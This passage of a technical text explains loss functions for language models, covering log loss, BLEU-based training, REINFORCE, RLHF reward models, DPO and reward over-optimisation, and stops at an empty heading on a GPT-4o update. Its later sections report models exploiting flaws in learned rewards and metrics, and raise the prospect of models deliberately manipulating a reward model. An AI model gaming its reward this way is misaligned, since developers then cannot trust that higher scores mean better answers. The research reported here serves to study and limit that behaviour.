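Those experiments mostly agree. In their own tests on the grid, Elmachtoub and Grigas found that squared error was about as good as SPO+ at degrees 1 and 2, and slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally did best. But with 5,000 training examples, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, did about as well as a linear model trained on SPO+, even though its training ignored the routes. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar test on a transport problem. As the true costs became less linear, decisions worsened most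 under squared error and least under a version of SPO+ designed for robust plans. That version led to better decisions than ordinary SPO+ even though its forecasts were less accurate.

The game maps in the benchmark fit this pattern less well. The model was an image network, and each square's cost depended on visible terrain, so a flexible enough network should be able to learn it. Yet every decision-focused method that Mandi and colleagues could run beat squared error, and by a wider margin on larger maps. They attribute this to larger maps having more places where a small error can change the path. If so, a decision loss can also help a flexible model that has not yet learned to predict precisely. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the advantage would remain with a larger network or more maps.

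All of this assumes that costs are linear in the unknown quantities. Otherwise, even a perfect forecast of the mean can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a shop pays 4 for each unit it stocks and loses 10 for each unit of demand it cannot meet. Liu's formula for the best order gives the 60% quantile of demand, so the designer should train on the quantile loss instead of squared error. Liu also cites work with Er that found cases with several products in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order, and the model has to predict a whole distribution.

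## Generating text: next-word prediction and whole-text quality

A planner can measure how many minutes a bad route adds, but nobody can measure the quality of a sentence so neatly, because most sentences have many good versions and readers disagree about which is best. Designers instead train language models to predict the next word of text that people have already written. Optimisers handle this loss very well, but it doesn't measure the quality of a finished text. In the mid-2010s, machine translation researchers tried training on scores for whole sentences. The scores usually rose, but human judges did not always notice an improvement. Language model training still begins with next-word prediction, and researchers disagree about how well its loss predicts what a model can do.

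### Log loss

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is cross-entropy with one class per token, also known as *log loss*. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.693 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. It equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives a perplexity of 50 for a good model trained on one of its data sets,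 and close to 10,000, the size of the vocabulary, for a model with random parameters.

The model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, so the slopes have the same form as ListNet's. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the slope for its score is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so a gradient step raises that score and lowers all the others. An article of 1,000 tokens provides 1,000 such corrections, and nobody has to label it. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, it also suits training on small random batches.

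Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model that minimised its expected value would produce each text as often as the people whose writing it learned from.

### Equal prices and borrowed beginnings

If a model is evenly split between "start" and "begin", the log loss is 0.693 whichever word the writer used. If it is evenly split between "5 mg" and "50 mg" in a prescription, the loss is also 0.693, counting each dose as one token. Resolving either uncertainty reduces the loss by the same amount, even though the choice of word hardly matters to a reader and the right dose could save a life. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this equal weighting would not matter, because the model would learn the right probabilities for both. A real model has limited capacity and has to leave some uncertainty unresolved, and training with log loss does not prioritise the doses.

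The model also learns to predict each token from words that a person wrote, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues call this mismatch *exposure bias*. If each word had a 2% chance of being wrong, about 40% of 25-word sentences would contain an error, and the model would have to continue from a kind of text that it never saw in training.

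One remedy, called Data as Demonstrator (DAD), sometimes feeds the model its own words during training but keeps the original text as the target. The model's words and the target text can then become misaligned. If the original is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again.

### BLEU

A score for the whole output would avoid both problems if it reflected what readers want. In machine translation the usual score was BLEU, which researchers introduced in 2002 as a quick substitute for human judges. It compares a translation with a reference that a person wrote. Let $p_n$ be the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, with a repeated sequence counting no more often than it occurs there. If the translation has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

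$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big)\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises translations that are too short. BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply it by 100. They pool the counts over a whole test set.

If the reference translation is "the patient should take 5 mg every morning before breakfast", a translation that differs only in having "50" instead of "5" matches 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 word pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, which gives a BLEU of 66. A translation that differs only in having "each" instead of "every" has the same number of matches at each length, so it also scores 66. Like log loss, BLEU therefore fails to distinguish a harmless synonym from a tenfold overdose. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, explain that automatic scoring of translations is hard because languages offer many ways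 to say the same thing, and that researchers have long debated how well such scores agree with human judgement.

BLEU scores the words that the model itself produced. But a small change in the parameters usually leaves the most probable words the same, so the score doesn't change either.

### The score-function gradient

The way round this is to let the model choose its output at random, according to its own probabilities, and to optimise the average score. Let $r(y)$ be the score of output $y$ and $p_w(y)$ the probability that a model with parameters $w$ produces it. The expected score is

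$$J(w) = \sum_y p_w(y)\, r(y)$$

The score of any given text is a fixed number. Only its probability depends on $w$, and the probability is smooth, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla p_w(y) = \sum_y p_w(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log p_w(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log p_w(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so a designer can estimate it by sampling a few texts, scoring each one and weighting the gradient of its log probability by its score. The score doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from BLEU or from a person. This estimate is the *score-function gradient*, and REINFORCE is the training method that uses it.

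Suppose a model has two possible outputs, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Let a single parameter $w$ set the probability of the first to $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w})$, and let $p$ currently be 0.5. The slope of $\log p$ is $1 - p = 0.5$, and the slope of $\log(1 - p)$ is $-p = -0.5$. Sampling the first output gives an estimate of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and sampling the second gives $0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$. The average is 0.1. Calculating the slope directly gives the same result, since the expected score is $0.2 + 0.4p$ and its slope is $0.4 \times p(1 - p) = 0.1$.

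Half of the samples in this example push the parameter the wrong way. Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from every score reduces this noise. It leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their slopes therefore add up to 0. With a baseline of 0.4, the average score, the two estimates become $0.2 \times 0.5$ and $-0.2 \times (-0.5)$. Both equal 0.1, so the noise disappears. With thousands of possible outputs, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

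The method also needs a model that is already fairly good. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences. A model with random parameters would almost never sample one that scores above zero, so it would have nothing to learn from. The method also gives only one score for a whole sentence, whereas log loss gives a correction at every token.

### Training translators on BLEU

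Ranzato and colleagues dealt with the poor starting point by training on log loss first. Their method, MIXER, then applies the score-function gradient to the last two or three words of each sentence and keeps log loss for the rest. Later stages extend the scored part towards the beginning until it covers the whole sentence. They tested MIXER on writing headlines for news articles, translating subtitles of German talks into English and captioning photographs. They used ROUGE-2, the share of word pairs in the reference that the output contains, for headlines and BLEU for the other tasks.

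| Training | Headlines (ROUGE-2) | Translation (BLEU) | Captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.80 |
| Log loss with some of the model's own words as input (DAD) | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks. In translation, though, DAD achieved 2.4 points of MIXER's 3-point BLEU gain without using BLEU in training, so most of the gain may come from practice with the model's own words. For headlines, the choice of score clearly mattered. Training on ROUGE gave a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for log loss and 9.32 for training on BLEU.

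In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) sampled up to 100 translations of each sentence instead of one. They added the reference translation, rescaled the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1, and maximised the average BLEU weighted by those probabilities. Starting from a model trained on log loss, the method raised BLEU from 29.9 to 31.3 on English–French and from 16.5 to 18.0 on English–German. On five Chinese–English test sets, it gained between 5 and 8 points. They suggest that the Chinese–English gains were larger because the data had four references for each sentence and because distant languages have more to gain from a score for the whole sentence.

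Two people also compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had produced them. One preferred the BLEU-trained model in 54% of cases and the original model in 22%. For the other, the figures were 53% and 25%. In this case, at least, a large gain in BLEU coincided with a real improvement.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, published a year later, in 2016, describes a much stronger model and a smaller gain. It explains that BLEU is unsuitable for single sentences. A sentence with no four-word match, for instance, has an unadjusted BLEU of zero, however good it is otherwise. The team therefore rewarded GLEU, which counts matching sequences of one to four words as a share of those in the output and as a share of those in the reference, then takes the lower share. They sampled 15 translations of each sentence, subtracted the average score from each as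 a baseline and kept a small weight on log loss for stability.

This raised BLEU on English–French from 38.95 to 39.92 but slightly lowered it on English–German, from 24.67 to 24.60. The team then combined eight English–French models and asked people to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6.

| English–French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models trained on log loss | 40.35 | 4.46 |
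| The same models after training on GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

BLEU rose by 0.8, but the rating did not improve. The sample was small and the gain may have been too little for people to notice, so this doesn't prove that the gain was worthless. The team was doubtful enough to leave the method out of its experiments on Google's production data.

### What the reward taught

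Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the score had caused the gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, they trained a German–English model further with a BLEU reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the experiment with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, BLEU rose to 30.72.

A constant reward has an average gradient of zero, but individual training steps still change the model. Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and both earn a reward of 1. Sampling the likely output raises its score $w$ by 0.1, in units of the step size, and sampling the other lowers $w$ by 0.9. About nine steps in ten make the likely output more likely, and with few samples the unlikely one may never be drawn to reverse the change. Choshen and colleagues suspect that much of the published gains come from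 this effect, which can raise BLEU by making already likely outputs more probable.

They also simulated how long the method takes to make the best word the model's first choice. Even with a noise-free reward, this happened within 100,000 steps only if the word had started in second place. In about half the cases where their translation model did not already rank the correct word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower.

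They also proved that the rescaling in minimum risk training stops it from maximising the expected score. In their example, the best value of a parameter is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected score only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that the reward does matter when the model has something new to learn. They further trained two translation models on subtitles of talks, one already trained on the same subtitles and the other on a different collection. The table gives BLEU scores on held-out talks.

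| Further training | Model that knew the subtitles | Model new to them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample at a time (best version) | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| BLEU reward, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Log loss on the reference translations | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward produced no improvement in either case, which contradicts the earlier result. Where the subtitles were new, training with the BLEU reward gained up to 6.7 points. Log loss gained 9, so if reference translations are available, training on them with log loss seems both simpler and better. The score-function gradient is more useful when someone can judge an output but there is no reference answer to train on.

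Training on a score also exposes the score's faults, because the optimiser finds whatever raises it. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used minimum risk training to examine newer translation metrics this way. The "universal translations" are outputs that BLEURT, one of these metrics, rates highly whatever the source sentence. Developers of language models later applied the same gradient to other rewards, such as the output of a reward model or the result of an automatic check.

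### Similar losses, different abilities

A current language model spends most of its training on log loss, in a first stage called *pretraining*. This stage is expensive, so developers would like to use its loss to predict how capable the finished model will be. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested this on five groups of models that differed in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. After pretraining, every model was trained further on reasoning tasks. A lower pretraining loss usually went with better reasoning. But in three of the five groups, some models with a lower loss did worse, and the weight decay that gave the lowest loss was not always the best choice for the final model.

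*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found a looser connection between pretraining loss and task performance in models trained on chemical formulas. Larger models, more data and more computation all reduced the loss, but results on individual chemistry tasks varied widely.

Two models can have the same average log loss but answer very different shares of questions correctly. Suppose that every question has one correct answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 1/2 on every question, while model B gives it a probability of 1 on 90% of questions and 1/1,024 on the rest. Both have an average log loss of 0.693. If each model answers each question once, A gets 50% right and B gets 90%. If each answers ten times and a checker picks out any correct answer, A solves 99.9% and B still solves about 90%.

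Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that separates the two. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the training data and $\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

for prompts and responses drawn from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so lower is better. With $N = 10$ it is 0 for model A and 10% for model B. The log loss regret is the average logarithm of the same ratio, and the coverage profile shows how much of that average comes from a few severe failures. The paper proves that a low value is necessary and sufficient for a model to succeed when it draws about $N$ answers and keeps the best.

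Low regret guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee is very weak for long texts. It limits failures to a share $\epsilon$ of prompts only with roughly $e^{\text{regret}/\epsilon}$ attempts, where the regret is for the whole response. If a 1,000-token response has a regret of 0.01 per token, the total is 10, and guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10% takes roughly $e^{100}$ attempts, or about $10^{43}$.

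Models do much better than this, and Chen, Huang and colleagues explain why. They prove that training on log loss improves coverage faster than it improves log loss itself, without the same penalty for length. For example, if an event happens once in 1,000 cases and the training set has 500 examples, there is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the set. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected log loss is infinite, but it leaves only 0.1% of cases uncovered.

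The theory assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that the training data include good answers to the task. The paper's experiments used an artificial problem about paths through graphs. Regret grew in proportion to answer length, while coverage did not change. During training, regret kept falling but coverage sometimes got worse, so the version with the lowest loss was not the best one for repeated attempts. Neither quantity can be measured directly for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. The paper therefore offers ways to choose between saved versions of a model by comparing them with each other.

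### Too much confidence for many attempts

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) observed a similar decline in a real language model. They used log loss to train Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, on 12,000 mathematics problems, teaching it to give the answer directly without showing any working. They tested it on 500 other problems and counted a problem as solved if any of $N$ sampled answers was correct.

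| Passes over the training data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

More training improved the model's first attempt at each problem but made further attempts less useful. The model had come to assign a very high probability to one answer, often a wrong one, so further samples mostly repeated it.

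The paper attributes the problem to a mismatch between log loss and repeated sampling. It describes minimising log loss as equivalent to maximising success on the first attempt, but the two agree only when the model can give every correct answer a probability of 1. Otherwise, log loss penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the success rate does. A model that is certain and right on one problem but certain and wrong on another has a 50% success rate and an infinite log loss. Much of the trouble therefore looks like overfitting, with the model becoming confident because that lowered the loss on problems it had already seen.

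Their remedy changes the loss to match the number of attempts. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, the new loss is the negative log probability of producing it at least once in $N$ tries:

$$-\log\big(1 - (1 - p)^N\big)$$

Its gradient is the log loss gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as $p$ grows. For $N = 256$, the factor is 0.88 when $p$ is 0.1%, 0.21 when $p$ is 1%, and about 0.00003 when $p$ is 5%. Once the model is likely to find the answer within 256 tries, training on that example practically stops. With $N = 1$, the formula is ordinary log loss.

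The new loss did better when $N$, the number of attempts in training, was close to the number in the test, so no single value of $N$ was best for every test. The problem was milder when the model wrote out its reasoning, as current systems usually do. After five passes, the version of the loss for 64 attempts solved 64.3% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 60.9% for log loss. On the first attempt, it solved only 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for log loss. On a benchmark of formal proofs, a related version raised the success rate within about 4,000 attempts from 37.4% to at most 39.5%.

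### The case for log loss at scale

Despite these exceptions, there is good evidence that log loss is the most dependable guide available during pretraining. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with several methods of stretching a limited supply of text. It measured each model's log loss on held-out text in bits per byte, a unit that doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Models with the same loss had about the same average accuracy on five language tasks, whatever their size or training method.

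On harder tasks such as mathematics and programming, small and medium-sized models solve almost no problems, so their accuracy is close to chance and shows little about which models are improving. The study instead measured the log loss of the correct answer, which falls well before a model starts to get answers right. These results also lay on one curve, but they are weaker evidence than the accuracy results because both axes measure log loss, one on general text and the other on answers.

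*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) cites earlier work that supports the same conclusion, in which many abilities appeared in models of different sizes once their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Task scores can also fluctuate erratically during pretraining. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) studies these fluctuations in seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters, using versions saved every few hundred to a thousand training steps.

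The conflicting results come from different comparisons. The single curve covers models that differ in size and data, tested straight after pretraining, with scores averaged over several tasks. The exceptions mostly involve further training, a single specialised task, many attempts at each answer, or models with similar losses. A developer can therefore use log loss to see whether a larger model or a new data set is worth its cost. When two saved versions have nearly equal losses, the chemistry study recommends testing both on a small set of examples from the task.

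## Human approval: a loss learned from comparisons

BLEU is a crude formula for translation quality, but nobody has a formula for a good answer to "explain my blood test to me", and often there is no reference answer either. But people can read two answers and pick the better one. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then trains a language model to get high scores from it. The reward model makes errors, and training the language model too hard on its scores makes the answers worse.

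### Three stages

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version for simulated robots and Atari games, in which 5,000 human judgements took about five hours of work. OpenAI later used the method to turn GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

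1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these with log loss. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict these comparisons.
3. The language model answered another set of about 31,000 prompts, and training raised the scores that the reward model gave its answers. No human labels were necessary at this stage.

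People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version, which was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The second stage assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in quality:

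$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a person chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the negative log-likelihood of that choice is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss that RankNet applies to pairs of search results, so gradient methods have no trouble with it.

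Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of the choices of other contractors. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but a model could be right more often than that. If every comparison split people 84 to 16, two people would agree 73% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

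### What comparisons leave out

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and let $g$ be the reward of A minus that of B. The average loss is $-0.6 \log \sigma(g) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-g)$, which is smallest at $g = \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. The result is the same whether the other 40% barely mind A or would be seriously harmed by following it. If everyone prefers A, but only because of a better-placed comma, the loss keeps falling as $g$ grows, so the fitted gap can become much larger than 0.405. Under the Bradley–Terry model, disagreement implies that two answers are close in quality. This is reasonable if people disagree because of random mistakes, but not if they want different things.

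People with different tastes can also produce comparisons that no set of rewards fits. Suppose three equally large groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Every answer wins as often as it loses, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the reward model gives each answer in a pair a probability of one half. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that could give each pair its own probability would reach 0.637. More data would not help, because one number per answer cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

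The loss also does not measure absolute quality. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so two excellent answers can produce the same comparison data as two useless ones.

The choices depend on who makes them and what they are told. Serrano and colleagues note that human ratings of translations may depend on which judges researchers recruit, how they word the questions and how much they pay. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which they said they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from different priorities from those used to judge the result. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers,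 and not to "human values" in general.

### The drift penalty

In the third stage, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from the first stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the answers similar to those the reward model has seen, and it discourages the language model from settling on a single kind of answer.

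Text consists of separate tokens, so the reward's gradient can't pass back through it. Designers therefore use a form of the score-function gradient, usually PPO, an algorithm that also limits how much each step changes the model. Ouyang and colleagues also kept some log loss on ordinary text, because without it the model got worse at standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

The best model under this objective has a simple form:

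$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that A and B were equally likely at the start and that the fitted gap between them is 0.405. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio of their probabilities becomes $e^{0.405} = 1.5$, so the model chooses A over B 60% of the time, as often as people do. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio becomes $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the model chooses A 98% of the time, even though people still choose it only 60% of the time.

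### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the best model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is hard to compute because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences. Substituting this expression into the loss, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, makes $Z(x)$ cancel:

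$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is an ordinary loss on pairs of texts that people have already compared. Training needs no sampling, and the slope is calculated directly from the probabilities of the two texts. In the example with a 60–40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when A is about 58 times as likely as B, as before. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

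DPO keeps the limits of the Bradley–Terry model and adds another weakness, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If A and B each start at 1% and fall to 0.5% and 0.05%, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.585, even though both answers have become rarer and the probability they lost has gone to answers that nobody compared.

The penalty also loses its effect if every recorded choice favours A, because the loss then keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, replace the logistic loss. IPO uses squared error, which has its minimum at a finite gap, and SLiC uses the hinge loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared all three methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) and found that models trained with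 IPO generally drifted least and were least prone to harm from too much training.

### Over-optimising the reward

Stiennon and colleagues measured that harm by training models to summarise Reddit posts, varying how hard each model optimised the reward, and asking people to compare the summaries with ones that the posts' authors had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, an effect researchers call *over-optimisation*. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly.

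Measuring the whole curve this way would require too many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against the proxy models and checked the results with the gold model.

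They used reinforcement learning and also a simpler method called best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The drift for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for the square root of the drift, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$, and then falls. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.2, the peak would come at a drift of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Halving $b$ would double both the peak gain and the $d$ at which it occurs. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $b$. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to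 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops being useful. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, an answer whose score is 2 above average has an expected quality 1 above average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

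More comparisons helped, but proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data clearly improved it. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift.

The drift penalty had surprisingly little effect. The gold score depended only on how far the model had drifted, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The team warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings and ran its other experiments without the penalty.

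### Later tests of the curves

Answer quality can also decline when a model is trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty strengths. Quality generally rose and then fell as the models drifted further from their starting point, and models with weak penalties often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the share of comparisons ordered correctly predicted answer quality well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so length cannot be its only cause.

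The curve from 2022 also fitted these results, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The judge was GPT-4, another language model, so the main limitation is the same as in the original study, which also didn't measure the difference between the judge's verdicts and what people want.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives a stronger reason to use a drift penalty. It compares ordinary RLHF with a version that encourages varied answers but does not tie the model to its starting point. With a well-tuned penalty, drift grew slowly after an initial rise. Without the penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at a level of drift that did not immediately cause collapse in either a smaller or a larger model. These results are compatible with the finding that the penalty works like early stopping, which is useful when nobody knows in advance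 how much drift is safe.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much drift a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ such draws lies about $s\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average. A drift of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ answers, while $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$. The smaller number limits the gain, which is at most

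$$s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. A hundred times as many comparisons therefore support only about 4.6 more units of drift.

They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the best gain closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The evidence is therefore strong for slowly diminishing returns but weaker for the exact formula.

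The theory also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any others, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. In the experiments, the team tested the proxy models on new prompts, so the theory can't fully explain why the rule fitted. They also used the gold model to find the best amount of optimisation, which a developer without one could not do. They have yet to test the rule with human preferences or with a language model trained on the reward.

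All the language models in these experiments had fewer than 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues expected their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Why an imperfect reward can still be the best choice

A learned reward only has to be better than the alternatives. Stiennon and colleagues compared their learned reward with ROUGE, the hand-written score for summaries, by using each to pick the best of many samples. Summary quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level, so the hand-written formula can be over-optimised too.

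ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched human judges' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained on log loss, but in only about 50%, no better than guessing, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. For the latter summaries, log probability did no better than ROUGE, while the reward models still matched human preferences 62% of the time.

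People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as big trained only on log loss. Part of the advantage came from length, because the reward model gave long summaries higher scores. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the feedback models by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65% of the time.

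A learned reward is also easier to repair. When a language model starts to exploit a fault in the reward, people can compare its new answers and the reward model can learn from their choices. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \log k$ to the final gain. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that later work on repeated retraining also found slower over-optimisation and diminishing gains.

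This is good evidence, though not proof, that an imperfect learned reward can beat any formula when people recognise quality but can't define it. Stiennon and colleagues tested only one hand-written score, and only by using it to pick among samples. The case for a learned reward is also weaker when a program can check the answer, as in many mathematics and programming tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

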